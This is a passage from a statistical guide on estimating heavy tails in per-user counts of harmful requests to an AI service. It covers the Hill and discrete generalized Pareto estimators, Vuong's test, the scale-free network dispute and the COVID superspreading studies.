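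The mean excess plot is a common check. For each threshold u, it shows the average amount by which users above the threshold exceed it. The plot rises in a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ) if ξ is between 0 and 1, and is flat for an exponential tail. In the invented data, the mean excess rises from 19 requests at u = 10 to 36 at u = 30, which suggests a heavy tail. But without the heaviest user, it is about 9 at both thresholds, so the plot is flat, as it would be for an exponential tail. The right-hand end of these plots always depends on a handful of people, so it is risky to draw strong conclusions from it.

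The generalized Pareto distribution covers both heavy and light tails. For a wide range of continuous distributions, the excess over a high threshold approximately follows

P(X − u > y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale (it is not the lognormal's σ). When ξ is positive this is a power law for large y. When ξ is zero it becomes the exponential e^(−y/σ), and when ξ is negative there is a maximum possible value. This flexibility costs precision. According to Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, the standard error of ξ̂ in large samples is about (1 + ξ)/√n, compared with ξ/√n for the Hill estimator. With 100 users above the threshold and ξ = 0.75, that is 0.175 instead of 0.075. It is usually worth paying, since the Hill estimator gets its precision by assuming the very thing a provider wants to find out.

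### Why tied counts cause trouble

The Hill estimator and the generalized Pareto distribution assume continuous measurements, in which ties are rare. Counts of harmful requests have many ties. In the Grok sample, for example, most users with a confirmed case had exactly one.

Suppose that 20 users made more than five harmful requests, 30 made exactly five, and others made four or fewer. Analysts often calculate the Hill estimate of a for the top user, then the top two, and so on down the ranking, using the next user's count as the threshold each time. If the values of ln(x/5) for the top 20 users add up to 16, the estimate is 20/16 = 1.25. Adding the tied users one by one leaves the sum at 16, because ln(5/5) is zero, so the estimate rises to 49/16 = 3.06 after 29 of them. Adding the last one lowers the threshold to four, which increases every logarithm by ln(5/4), and the estimate falls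 to 1.84. These changes come only from where the list is cut. Adding all the tied users at once avoids the rise to 3.06, but the estimate still jumps from 1.25 to 1.84 when the threshold moves from five to four.

The effect is common in real data. Wang (2026), in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, fitted tails to 3,440 network datasets, which count each node's links. In 9.9% of them, including more or fewer of the nodes tied at the chosen threshold moved the estimate of a across 2, which changed the conclusion about whether the variance is finite. Switching between a continuous and a discrete fit to the same data changed that conclusion in 10.6% of cases.

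Ties can do even more damage to the continuous generalized Pareto fit. In a simulation in *Discrete Extremes* (Hitz, Davis and Samorodnitsky, 2017), the true ξ was 0.5, and each sample had 8,000 counts, of which about 700 reached the threshold of 2. The continuous fit gave an average ξ̂ of 8.27 and an estimated probability of about one in 126 for a one-in-10,000 event. This happened because many counts equalled the threshold exactly, so their excess was zero. The continuous density at zero is 1/σ, which has no upper limit, so the fit can reach a very high likelihood by making σ almost zero. Shifting the counts by ½ reduced the error but overcorrected, giving an average ξ̂ of 0.37.

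The discrete generalized Pareto distribution solves this by giving each integer its own probability:

P(X = u + j, given X ≥ u) = (1 + ξj/σ)^(−1/ξ) − (1 + ξ(j + 1)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

for j = 0, 1, 2, … No probability can exceed 1, so a pile of tied users can't push the likelihood towards infinity. In the same simulation the average ξ̂ was 0.49, as good as the result from the data before rounding. Daouia, Stupfler and Usseglio-Carleve (2023), in *Extreme value modelling of SARS-CoV-2 community transmission using discrete generalized Pareto distributions*, applied it to the number of people each patient infected, and found that the estimates changed far more smoothly with the threshold than the Hill or continuous ones did.

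The discrete version also suits the negative binomial, whose tail falls by a nearly constant factor with each extra request. Hitz and colleagues show that the discrete theory covers such tails, with ξ = 0, while the continuous theory doesn't. The discrete version is therefore a sensible default for harmful requests, where the analyst doesn't know in advance whether the tail is exponential or a power law.

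A positive ξ̂ does not prove that the tail follows a power law at arbitrarily high counts. Belzile and Davison note that some distributions approach their limiting ξ so slowly that a different value describes the data better at any realistic threshold. In the 100-million-user example, the Poisson-lognormal has a limiting ξ of zero, but around 1,000 requests its tail resembles one with a ξ of about 0.8.

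### Fitting the negative binomial and the Poisson-lognormal

A negative binomial can describe all users, including those with no harmful requests. Its log-likelihood is

ℓ(m, k) = Σ ln P(xᵢ)

where P is the formula from the previous section and the sum runs over everyone. The best m is simply the mean count, and a computer searches for the best k.

This fit mostly reflects ordinary users. In the Grok sample, 95.8% of users have a count of zero and another 3.3% have a count of one, so the model will match these groups closely and extrapolate to the heaviest users. A fit to the tail alone uses only the n users with counts of at least u, and divides each probability by the chance of reaching the threshold:

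ℓᵤ(m, k) = Σ ln P(xᵢ) − n ln[1 − P(0) − P(1) − … − P(u − 1)]

Daouia and colleagues use this kind of conditional likelihood to compare the negative binomial with the discrete generalized Pareto distribution. Any such comparison must condition both models on the same threshold, or their likelihoods will describe different sets of users. In the conditional fit, m is not the average count of the users in the data. If the tail contains few users, many combinations of m and k may fit it almost equally well. Setting u = 1 removes only the zeros, which is right for logs that omit users with no recorded harmful request.

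The Poisson-lognormal takes more computing, because software has to approximate its integral numerically, as *A simulation study comparing likelihood and non-likelihood approaches in analyzing overdispersed count data* (2008) notes. Writing a user's rate as e^(μ + σz), where z follows a standard normal distribution, turns the integral into an average over z:

P(X = x) ≈ Σ wⱼ × Poisson(x; e^(μ + σzⱼ))

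The program picks a grid of values zⱼ, calculates the Poisson probability of x at each one, and adds these probabilities up with weights wⱼ based on the normal curve. It does this for every count that occurs in the data, adds the logarithms over all users to get the log-likelihood, and then tries other values of μ and σ until the log-likelihood stops rising. To fit only the users above a threshold, it uses the same division as before.

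Large counts need care because only a narrow range of rates could plausibly have produced them. For a count of 1,000 with σ = 4.24, as in the 100-million-user example, nearly all of the probability comes from values of z within about 0.02 of a single point. A grid with steps of 0.1 could skip over that range and give the heaviest users' counts a probability close to zero. Good software therefore centres the grid on that point separately for each count.

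A lognormal mixture with two groups has five parameters to estimate. The search for their best values can get stuck at a poor solution, so it is worth starting from several guesses.

### Software

Free packages carry out Clauset and colleagues' procedure. *powerlaw* (Alstott, Bullmore and Plenz, 2013) describes one for Python. The package treats data as continuous unless the user sets "discrete=True", which is easy to overlook and matters a great deal for small counts. When Clauset and colleagues applied the continuous formula to their simulated counts, with u = 1 and a true α of 2.5, they got an estimate of 4.46. *Estimating the exponent of discrete power law data* (2015), a blog post, provides short Python code for the exact discrete estimate and calls the continuous formula "terrible" in this situation.

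*The poweRlaw package*, for R, fits discrete and continuous power laws as well as lognormal and Poisson distributions. The lognormal in these packages describes the counts themselves, whereas the Poisson-lognormal assumes that users' underlying rates are lognormal. The difference is small for counts in the hundreds but large for counts of one or two.

### How many users are left above the threshold?

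The choice of threshold can matter more than the estimator. Using data on the number of people affected by American power cuts, Alstott and colleagues obtained an α of 2.27 with a threshold of 230, which minimized D, and an α of 1.22 with a threshold of 1. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 ways to choose a threshold, which suggests that none is clearly best.

The smallest-distance rule has known faults. Corral, Deluca and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2012), in *A practical recipe to fit discrete power-law distributions*, report that the method can reject a power law even for data simulated from one, and propose a simpler criterion. The result can also depend on the thresholds searched. For a network of scientific co-authors, Wang's unrestricted search kept 58 people and estimated a at 6.05, while a search limited to larger groups kept 579 and estimated 3.02. Wang also proves that, in two standard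 network models, the version of the rule that uses the Hill estimator picks a threshold at which the remaining bias is about as large as the random error. The usual confidence intervals are then centred in the wrong place, however large the network.

Many analysts instead plot the estimate against the threshold and choose a threshold from a range where the estimate is roughly flat. Daouia and colleagues do this and call it by its informal name, "eyeballing". The choice is subjective, but the plot shows readers how much the estimate depends on it, so the plot is worth publishing even when an automatic rule picks the threshold. Some newer models avoid a sharp cut-off. The one in *An extended generalized Pareto regression model for count data* (2022) adds a component for small counts so that it can describe all users at once. *Flexible model for varying levels of zeros and outliers in count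 data* (2025) takes a similar approach and says that it permits lower thresholds. More users then contribute to the estimate, but the behaviour of the added users may be a poor guide to that of the extreme ones.

Belzile and Davison suggest at least 20 observations above the threshold for a generalized Pareto fit. Clauset and colleagues recommend about 50 for estimating α when the threshold is known, and about 1,000 for finding the threshold reliably. Even a large data set can fall short of 1,000. In one that Clauset and colleagues used, which counts papers written by mathematicians and other authors, only 988 of 401,445 people were above the chosen threshold of 133 papers.

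If the counts follow the power law, a threshold of 100 requests would leave about 1,100 people for the provider with 100 million users, and the standard error of α would be about 0.03. A threshold of 1,000 would leave 87 people and a standard error of about 0.12. In the far smaller Grok sample, only 170 users had two or more cases, so a threshold of 2 leaves too few people to test whether that threshold is right.

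Uncertainty about ξ may matter less if the provider mainly wants to know how many users will pass some high count. In Belzile and Davison's rainfall data from Padua, the generalized Pareto estimates of ξ varied considerably with the threshold, but the estimated size of a once-in-a-century rainfall stayed nearly constant because changes in σ offset changes in ξ.

Standard errors such as (α̂ − 1)/√n treat the threshold as known, so they understate the uncertainty when the threshold was chosen using the same data. Clauset and colleagues recommend a bootstrap, which draws about 1,000 samples with replacement from the observed users, each the same size as the original, and repeats the whole procedure on each sample, including the choice of threshold. For the sizes of 203,785 forest fires, the procedure chose a threshold of 6,324 acres and left 521 fires in the tail, but the bootstrap uncertainty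 in that count was plus or minus 6,801.

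## How can a power law be told from a negative binomial or a lognormal?

*Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions* (2012) points out that the maximum-likelihood estimate of α depends on the data only through their geometric mean. The ten users in the earlier example, who made between 10 and 120 requests, gave an α̂ of 2.32. Ten users who made 20 requests each would give 2.34, even though their counts are nothing like a power law.

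An analyst therefore needs to check both whether a power law is plausible and whether another model fits better, because a power law can fit better than the alternatives and still be implausible. Clauset and colleagues found this for the sizes of files downloaded at a research laboratory, where the power law fitted better than the lognormal and the exponential but all the candidates fitted poorly.

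### Is the model plausible?

Clauset and colleagues test plausibility with a bootstrap, which compares the real data with artificial data that do follow the fitted power law:

1. Fit the power law, including its threshold u, and record the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance D between the data and the fit.
2. Create an artificial data set with the same number of users. If a share w of the real users reach the threshold, draw each artificial count from the fitted power law with probability w. Otherwise copy the count of a random real user below the threshold.
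3. Fit a new power law to the artificial data, again including the threshold, and record the distance between the two.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets with a larger distance than the real one.

Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less. About 2,500 artificial data sets give a p-value accurate to roughly 0.01. Step 3 needs a new fit for each artificial data set because a fitted power law lies closer to the data than the power law that generated them. Without refitting, the artificial distances would be too large, so p would be too high and the test would accept bad models too often. The same test works for a negative binomial or a Poisson-lognormal if the artificial counts come from that model.

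The test result depends heavily on the amount of data. Clauset and colleagues drew samples from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, and with 100 observations or fewer the average p-value was above 0.1 for all three, too high to rule out a power law. Alstott and colleagues argue that real data always contain some imperfection, so with enough observations every simple model fails. A provider with millions of users could reject a power law because of a small bump at a daily usage limit, even if it forecast extreme users well. This is a good reason to put more weight on comparisons between models.

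### Which model fits better?

The usual comparison is the log-likelihood ratio. For each user, take the logarithm of the probability that each model gives to that user's count, and subtract:

dᵢ = ln P₁(xᵢ) − ln P₂(xᵢ)

R = Σ dᵢ

A positive R favours model 1. But R varies by chance, so its sign alone can mislead. Vuong's test, published in 1989, estimates how much R varies from the spread of the individual differences:

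s² = (1/n) Σ (dᵢ − R/n)²

V = R / (s√n)

If the two models fit equally well, V approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples. The two-sided p-value is the probability, under this distribution, of a value at least as far from zero as the observed V.

In the ten-user example, Model 1 is the power law with α = 2.32. Model 2 is an exponential tail, P(x) = (1 − q)q^(x−10), which is the form a negative binomial with k = 1 takes from the threshold of 10 upward. The users' counts exceed the threshold by an average of 19.3 requests, so the best-fitting q is 19.3/20.3, or 0.951.

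| Count | ln P, power law | ln P, exponential | Difference d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (two users) | −2.09 | −3.01 | 0.92 each |
| 11 | −2.31 | −3.06 | 0.75 |
| 12 | −2.51 | −3.11 | 0.60 |
| 14 | −2.87 | −3.21 | 0.34 |
| 17 | −3.32 | −3.36 | 0.04 |
| 21 | −3.81 | −3.57 | −0.25 |
| 30 | −4.64 | −4.02 | −0.62 |
| 48 | −5.73 | −4.93 | −0.80 |
| 120 | −7.86 | −8.57 | 0.71 |

The differences add up to R = 2.61, so the data are about 14 times more probable under the power law. Their standard deviation s is 0.603, which gives V = 2.61/(0.603 × √10) = 1.37 and a p-value of 0.17. This result is inconclusive, and the normal approximation is rough with only 10 users. If 100 users had the same mix of counts, V would be 4.3 and the p-value about 0.00001.

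The power law fits better than the exponential at both ends of the table and worse in the middle. The user with 120 requests makes the fitted exponential decay more slowly, so it predicts too few users near the threshold.

Fixing k at 1 makes the negative binomial fit worse. If k can vary, the best fit has k close to zero, where the probabilities fall like 1/x multiplied by an exponential, and R drops to about 1. Rejecting a plain exponential therefore does not rule out the negative binomial, which has to be fitted separately.

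Information criteria also start from the log-likelihood ℓ, but add a penalty for each of a model's r fitted parameters:

AIC = 2r − 2ℓ

BIC = r ln n − 2ℓ

Lower AIC and BIC values are better. The BIC penalty is larger than the AIC penalty once there are eight or more users. In the example each model has one parameter, so the penalties cancel, and the AIC is 76.5 for the power law and 81.7 for the exponential. This gap of about five is just twice R, and by Vuong's test an R of this size could easily be chance. Many analysts would take such a gap as fairly good evidence, so V should be reported alongside the AIC.

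Held-out likelihood needs no penalty for complexity, because an overcomplicated model tends to do badly on users it was not fitted to. The analyst fits each model to some of the users and adds up the log-probabilities it gives to the counts of the others. For example, when both models are fitted to the nine lighter users, the chance that a further user in the tail makes exactly 120 requests is about 1 in 6,300 under the power law and 1 in 850,000 under the exponential. That one user creates a log-likelihood difference of 4.9, compared with 0.71 when the fit included them. Held-out scores for heavy tails can depend on which part of the data contains the heaviest user, so it is best to repeat the split many times.

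All these comparisons assume that users are independent. If one operator runs a thousand accounts from the same script, those accounts are closer to one observation than to a thousand, and counting them separately makes V far too large.

### Models must be compared on the same users

Both likelihoods must cover exactly the same observations, which is the rule analysts most easily break. The power law has a log-likelihood of −37.2 when fitted to the ten users with at least 10 requests, and −57.4 when fitted to all 16 users with at least six. The second figure is lower mainly because the likelihood multiplies 16 probabilities instead of ten, so it doesn't show that the second fit is worse.

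AICs can't be meaningfully compared when the power law is fitted only to users above a threshold and the negative binomial is fitted to everyone. The power law has a large advantage because it is fitted to only a few users. The comparison is also meaningless if one model gives probabilities for whole numbers and the other gives densities for continuous values.

One fair way to compare the models is to use only users above a common threshold, with the conditional likelihoods from the previous section. Broido and Clauset (2019) do this in *Scale-free networks are rare*. They note that their choice of threshold slightly favours the power law, because they use the one at which the power law fits best, and another model might do better with a different one. Repeating the comparison at several thresholds would show how much this matters.

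The other fair design combines the power law with a model for counts below u, so that it also covers all users. The simplest such model gives each count below u its observed share of users. With u = 10, this adds ten parameters, one for each count from 0 to 9. AIC or BIC can then compare the combined model with a negative binomial fitted to all users.

Gillespie (2014), in *A complete data frame work for fitting power law distributions*, uses a smoother version:

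P(x) = g(x) D(x) / C

Here g is a power law or lognormal, and C makes the probabilities add up to 1. The function D(x) (not the distance D) lowers the probabilities of small counts and approaches 1 as x grows, so the tail keeps the shape of g. One choice is D(x) = 1 − exp(−φ₀ − φ₁(x − 1) − φ₂(x − 1)²), with three parameters to fit. The model starts at x = 1, so users with no harmful requests need a separate hurdle component.

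Fitting only the tail and fitting the full data can give different answers. Clauset and colleagues compared a power law with a lognormal for citations of scientific papers, using only the 3,455 of 415,229 papers above a threshold of 160 citations. The result was inconclusive (V = −0.14, p = 0.89). Gillespie fitted both models, each with an adjusted body, to all the cited papers in the same collection, and the lognormal fitted better than the power law by 1,734 BIC points.

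Most of that difference probably comes from ordinary papers, which far outnumber the highly cited ones. An unadjusted lognormal did worse than the adjusted power law, which also suggests that the body of the distribution matters a lot. The second design is better for finding a model that describes everyone, but the comparison above a threshold is more relevant for forecasting extreme users, even though it is more often inconclusive.

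### Why the lognormal is harder to reject

In the example with 100 million users, a power law is much easier to tell from a negative binomial than from a lognormal. If the example's power law is correct, about 1,100 people make at least 100 requests. R would typically favor the power law over a negative binomial fitted to those people by a few hundred, because the negative binomial's tail falls exponentially and some of them make tens of thousands of requests. If the Poisson-lognormal is correct instead, about 1,840 people make at least 100 requests. R would then favor the Poisson-lognormal over a fitted power law by only about 2 on average, so Vuong's test would usually be inconclusive even though the power law is wrong.

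Clauset and colleagues examined 24 real data sets and found 17 consistent with a power law. They ruled out the exponential for all but three of the 24, but ruled out the lognormal only for the file-download data. They found the power law truly convincing only for the frequency of words in *Moby-Dick*, and even there the test against the lognormal was inconclusive.

Large samples don't always rule out an exponential tail, because some tails really are light. In Broido and Clauset's much larger collection of networks, the exponential beat the power law in 41% of cases and lost in 33%. A power law with an exponential cutoff beat the pure power law in almost half of Clauset and colleagues' data sets and in 56% of Broido and Clauset's.

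An inconclusive test means that the data cannot separate the two models, so it does not support a power law. The models may still give very different forecasts beyond the largest observed count. Clauset and colleagues tested their method on simulated power-law and lognormal data. Choosing a model by the sign of R alone often gave the wrong answer in samples of moderate size. Allowing "undecided" as an answer reduced the errors to a few in a thousand.

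A provider with an inconclusive result should therefore report forecasts from both models. Alstott and colleagues recommend also considering how the data arose, and running an experiment if several explanations remain. One such experiment would be to block some users' first requests at random, as suggested earlier.

### When one model contains the other

Vuong's test assumes that neither model is a special case of the other. This assumption fails when comparing a power law with a power law with a cutoff, because the first is a special case of the second. It also fails when comparing a Poisson distribution with a negative binomial, because the Poisson is the limit of the negative binomial as k becomes very large. In these comparisons, the larger model never has a lower maximum likelihood. If the smaller model is correct, the two fits become nearly identical as the sample grows, so both R/√n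 and s shrink towards zero. V then no longer follows a normal distribution, so its p-value is wrong.

For nested models, the usual test compares 2|R| with a chi-squared distribution that has one degree of freedom for each extra parameter. For the sizes of people's email address books, Clauset and colleagues found that adding a cutoff to the power law raised the log-likelihood by 1.89. Doubling that gives 3.78 and a p-value of 0.05, which is some evidence for a cutoff. The exact p-value is about half as large, because the cutoff parameter cannot be negative and a pure power law lies at the edge of its range. Even this correction fails when comparing a two-group lognormal mixture with a single lognormal, so it is safer to compute the p-value by simulating data from the single lognormal.

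Above a threshold, the power law is a limiting case of the lognormal. If σ grows and μ falls so that μ/σ² stays at −(α − 1), the lognormal's slope on logarithmic axes approaches −α everywhere, and the curve approaches a power law. For the ten users, the best-fitting lognormal is practically identical to the power law, so R is close to zero.

If the software lets μ and σ take any value, a lognormal will hardly ever fit meaningfully worse than a power law. At best, the power law will fit about equally well, and would then score better on AIC or BIC because it has one fewer parameter. If the power law fits clearly better, that may only mean that the software restricted the lognormal's parameters or stopped searching too early, so the fitted values of μ and σ are worth checking.

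### The dispute over scale-free networks

Network scientists have argued about these tests for years. They study each node's degree, which is the number of links it has, such as a person's friendships or a web page's hyperlinks. In 1999 Barabási and Albert reported that degrees in three real networks followed power laws, and proposed that new nodes are more likely to link to well-connected ones. Such networks became known as scale-free, and researchers soon claimed to have found them in a wide range of fields.

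Broido and Clauset used the bootstrap and Vuong's test to look for power laws in the degrees of 928 networks. Some networks produced several sets of degrees, for example one for incoming links and one for outgoing links. In only 29% of networks was a power law plausible above some threshold for at least half of these sets. Only 4% met the strictest standard, which required nearly all sets to have a plausible power law, at least 50 nodes in the tail, an α between 2 and 3, and no alternative distribution that fit better. The lognormal fit better than the power law in 48% of networks and worse in 12%, and the comparison was inconclusive in the other 40%. Networks of fungi and slime moulds, which few people would expect to follow a power law, made up 28% of the collection. Leaving them out raised the 29% to 40% and the 4% to 5%.

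Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, objected that real data never follow a pure power law. They use a wider definition from extreme-value theory, which requires only that

S(x) = L(x) x^(−a)

where L(x) varies slowly, meaning that L(tx)/L(x) approaches 1 as x grows, for any fixed t. L could be a constant or a logarithm, and the distribution can have any shape at all below some count. They estimated ξ with three methods, the Hill estimator and two that can also detect light tails. They called a network power-law if all three estimates exceeded 1/4, which corresponds to an α below 5. By this standard, 49% of the undirected networks in their collection of 115 were power-law. Among directed networks, 24% qualified for both incoming and outgoing links, and 82% for at least one of them.

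Voitalov and colleagues argue that no statistical test can establish whether a finite sample comes from this wider class. In one of their examples, 99.98% of values are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the rest follow a power law with ξ = 1. A sample of fewer than 5,000 will usually contain nothing from the tail. Data on harmful use could well have this problem, because extreme users may be fewer than one in 5,000. In another example, a power law has an exponential cutoff at 500, but a sample looks like a pure power law unless its size is well above 500.

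But an estimate above 1/4 doesn't rule out a lognormal. The Poisson-lognormal in the example with 100 million users would probably pass, because its tail looks much like a power law around 1,000 requests. Passing is better evidence that a tail is heavy over the observed range than that it is a power law.

A different objection is that networks are finite. A node in a network of N nodes can have at most N − 1 links, so even an ideal power law must bend downwards near that limit. Serafino, Cimini and colleagues (2019), in *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects*, tested whether this explains the departures from power laws that Broido and Clauset found. From each of about 200 networks, they drew random subnetworks with a quarter, half and three quarters of the nodes. If network size alone causes the bend, the bend should move predictably as the network shrinks, and rescaling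 should make the curves coincide. This worked for many biological, computer and information networks, but infrastructure, transport and social networks often deviated markedly.

This argument applies poorly to harmful requests. The number of users on a service does not limit how many requests one of them can make, and removing other users does not change a person's count. A rate limit can bend the tail, but the bend stays at the same count however many users there are.

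Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Broido and Clauset ask whether the observed degrees above a threshold follow a pure power law, while Voitalov and colleagues allow deviations that disappear only as degrees approach infinity. *Extended Scale-Free Networks* (Charpentier and Flachaire, 2019) shows how a network can meet the second definition but not the first. A random part of a scale-free network follows a power law only approximately, with a deviation that shrinks as the degree grows. A strict test can detect this deviation and reject the power law. *Rare and everywhere* (Holme, 2019) describes one camp that treats scale-free networks as ideal objects of infinite size and another that treats them as real, finite ones.

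The choice of networks also matters, since Voitalov and colleagues included only those with more than 1,000 nodes. A wider definition of a power-law tail does not change Broido and Clauset's finding that a lognormal did at least as well as a power law in 88% of networks, because that finding comes from comparing the two distributions over the observed range.

A provider's question is closer to Broido and Clauset's, because the provider has a finite number of users and wants to know about counts at or somewhat beyond the largest it has seen. Even so, strictly rejecting the power law may matter little if the data depart from it only slightly and the forecasts barely change. Holme says most network scientists had already accepted that whether a distribution is heavy-tailed matters far more than whether a power law fits it. Likewise, for the provider with 100 million users, ruling out the negative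 binomial mattered far more than choosing between the power law and the lognormal.

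## What did the dispute over disease superspreading show?

The number of people each patient infects is distributed much like the number of harmful requests each user makes. Most patients infect nobody, while a few "superspreaders" infect dozens. Between 2020 and 2023, several research groups disagreed about whether the tail of these counts falls exponentially, like a negative binomial's, or as a power law. Some had data on nearly every traced patient in a region, while others had only a collection of extreme events. A provider or researcher with incomplete logs faces much the same problem when choosing a tail for harmful requests per user.

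The negative binomial became the standard model after *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (Lloyd-Smith et al., 2005), which estimated k at about 0.16 for SARS. Estimates for COVID-19 vary widely. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* puts k at about 0.1, and *Superspreading of SARS-CoV-2*, a systematic review of 9,591 patients from 259 studies, puts it at 0.27. All three figures describe how unequally patients spread the disease if the negative binomial is right, but they don't test whether its tail fits the data.

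### Sixty events from two viruses

Wong and Collins (2020), in *Evidence that coronavirus superspreading is fat-tailed*, studied the tail directly by searching the scientific literature for events in which one person had infected more than six others. They found 45 for SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, and 15 for SARS-CoV, the related virus that causes SARS. Because such events are scarce, they pooled the two sets. The average event had 19.7 infections and the largest, in Hong Kong, had 187.

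A survival plot, a mean excess plot and the Hill estimator all suggested a power-law tail with an exponent α between 1 and 2. This α is the exponent of the survival function, written a so far. Falcó and Corral (2021) point out in *Finite-time scaling for epidemic processes with power-law superspreading events* that the probabilities themselves fall with an exponent one higher, between 2 and 3. An a below 2 means an infinite variance and a ξ above 0.5.

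Wong and Collins compared the events with a negative binomial that has a mean of 3 and k = 0.1. Under that model, about one in 3,000 events with more than six infections would reach 187, and the chance of seeing at least one that large among 60 such events is about 2%. Under a power law with a = 1.7, one in 300 would reach 187, and the chance rises to about 18%. The largest event therefore favours the power law, but not overwhelmingly.

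They also checked whether poor data could have produced the result. In one test they multiplied each count by a random number between 0.5 and 1.5, and in another they deleted up to ten events at random. They ran each test 10,000 times, and the estimated ξ stayed above 0.5. But deleting events at random does not reproduce the selection in published data, because small events are more likely than large ones to go unpublished.

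Another check addressed selection more directly. Wong and Collins treated the published events as the largest in their local outbreaks and simulated the largest counts from negative binomials with many different means and values of k. Even after they merged or replaced up to 40% of the simulated entries, the simulated events did not resemble the real ones. This is decent evidence against the negative binomial, but the lognormal remains possible because they did not simulate it.

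### What a second analysis changed

Daouia and colleagues reanalysed the same 60 events. The two largest were SARS events, although SARS accounted for only a quarter of the sample. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test of whether the two viruses' events came from the same distribution gave a p-value of 0.015. They therefore analysed the viruses separately and added contact-tracing data from India and South Korea that included patients who had infected nobody.

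| Data | People or events | Estimator | ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both viruses, pooled | 60 | Hill | about 0.6 |
| SARS-CoV-2 events | 45 | Hill | 0.35–0.45 |
| SARS-CoV-2 events | 45 | Discrete generalized Pareto | about 0.25 |
| Two Indian states, 2020 | 88,527 | Discrete generalized Pareto | 0.24 |
| South Korea, summer 2021 | 33,903 | Discrete generalized Pareto | 0.21 |
| South Korea, early 2020 | 5,165 | Discrete generalized Pareto | low, possibly zero |

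Separating the viruses accounts for a little over half of the fall in ξ from 0.6 to 0.25. The rest comes from replacing the Hill estimator with the discrete generalized Pareto fit, which handles tied counts and doesn't assume a heavy tail. The fall matters for forecasts because events with ten times as many infections are about 50 times rarer if ξ is 0.6, but 10,000 times rarer if it is 0.25. The variance is also finite at 0.25.

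Daouia and colleagues got almost the same ξ from the 45 published events and the 88,527 Indian patients once they analysed both in the same way, so selection alone does not explain Wong and Collins's result. But the match is this close partly by luck, because 45 events give a standard error of about 0.19 for ξ. The published events are therefore compatible with anything from an exponential tail to a ξ of about 0.5. Daouia and colleagues also conclude that the variance is infinite for SARS, but the evidence for this is even weaker, because 15 events give a standard error of roughly 0.4.

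Selection may have had more effect on how common superspreaders appear. In the systematic review, 3% of patients infected more than five people, compared with 0.7% in the Indian data. Researchers may be more likely to write up large events, although lockdowns and incomplete tracing could also have lowered the Indian figure. Daouia and colleagues' data on whole clusters of cases also suggest selection. The median cluster had 33 people in a database built from media reports and five in one built from government reports, though the two mostly cover different places.

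The two South Korean datasets show that a single very large count is much less informative about the tail than many large counts. Wong and Collins had used the earlier dataset as support for a heavy tail. Daouia and colleagues could not exclude an exponential tail there, because the 90% confidence interval for ξ included zero at a threshold of 10. Only 17 of the 5,165 patients had infected ten or more people, so this is weak evidence either way. In the later dataset the interval excluded zero over a range of thresholds, even though its most infectious patient infected 32 people, compared with 51 in the earlier one.

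### How pooling makes a tail look heavier

Mixing two groups can produce an apparently heavy tail when neither group has one. Suppose that three quarters of the users above some threshold exceed it by 8 requests on average, that the other quarter exceed it by 40, and that both groups have exponential tails. The mean excess of the combined users is 16 requests at that threshold and 31 at a threshold 20 requests higher, because most of the users who remain come from theKsecond group. Treating that rise as a power law would give a ξ of about 0.4. The mean excess eventually levels off at 40, because an exponential tail has a constant mean excess. But if the sample started with 60 users above the original threshold, only about four would exceed it by 50 requests or more, too few to show the levelling off.

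Pooling makes sense when a provider wants to forecast the heaviest users on its whole service, because that forecast needs the combined tail. The pooled counts describe that tail correctly if each group appears in its true proportion. Wong and Collins's ratio of 45 events to 15 instead depended on what researchers had published about two separate epidemics, and it doesn't match any real population of patients. A collection that combined a few malware developers from threat reports with heavy users from ordinary chat logs would have the same fault, because its tail would depend on how many of each the researcher happened to find.

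Some methods fall between pooling all the data and analysing each group alone. *Transmission dynamics of Nipah virus in Bangladesh and India, 2001–2026* gives each outbreak its own average number of infections but assumes that all outbreaks share one k. *Optimal pooling and distributed inference for the tail index and extreme quantiles* combines estimates of ξ from separate samples that can differ in size and distribution, although its theory assumes continuous data.

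A provider could use a model like the Nipah one for types of misuse with few users, so that data on the common types inform the estimates for the rarer ones. But the model assumes that misuse is equally concentrated among users in every type. If one type has a much heavier tail than the others, a shared k will hide it, so the provider should first fit the larger types separately and check whether their values of k are similar.

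### The negative binomial still failed

Daouia and colleagues found a much lighter tail than Wong and Collins had, but that doesn't mean the negative binomial fits well. *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* (Kremer, Torneri and colleagues, 2021) compared the negative binomial with the Poisson-lognormal and two other models on data from Hong Kong (290 patients), Rwanda (795) and the two Indian states (84,965). The Poisson-lognormal had the lowest AIC in all three datasets. Its AIC was lower than the negative binomial's by only about 4 in Hong Kong and 2 in Rwanda, but by 994 in India.

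The size of the failure is easier to see in the counts. The table compares the counts for the 88,527 Indian patients in Daouia and colleagues' data with those expected from the models that Kremer and colleagues fitted to a slightly smaller version of the same data.

| People infected | Observed patients | Negative binomial | Poisson-lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 17,493 | 15,600 | 17,100 |
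| 10 or more | 106 | 16 | 110 |
| 20 or more | 9 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 30 or more | 3 | 0.000005 | 2 |

The negative binomial, with k close to 0.51 here, predicts too few patients who infected exactly one person and practically none who infected 20. The Poisson-lognormal has the same number of parameters and comes close to the observed number in every row. Most of these patients had small counts, so the fitting did not force it to match the nine most extreme ones.

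Daouia and colleagues' clearly positive ξ for India doesn't establish a power law, because a lognormal model fits the same extreme counts. Kremer and colleagues also tried a discrete Pareto distribution, which has a power-law tail, and found no evidence that it described the full range of counts better.

The negative binomial and Poisson-lognormal models gave similar estimates of how concentrated infections were. According to Kremer and colleagues, the most infectious 19.1% of Indian patients caused 80% of infections under the negative binomial, compared with 19.5% under the Poisson-lognormal. But the expected number of patients who infect 20 or more people differed about a thousandfold between the models. A provider could use either model to estimate how much misuse comes from its top fifth of users, but its forecast of extreme users would depend heavily on which model it chose.

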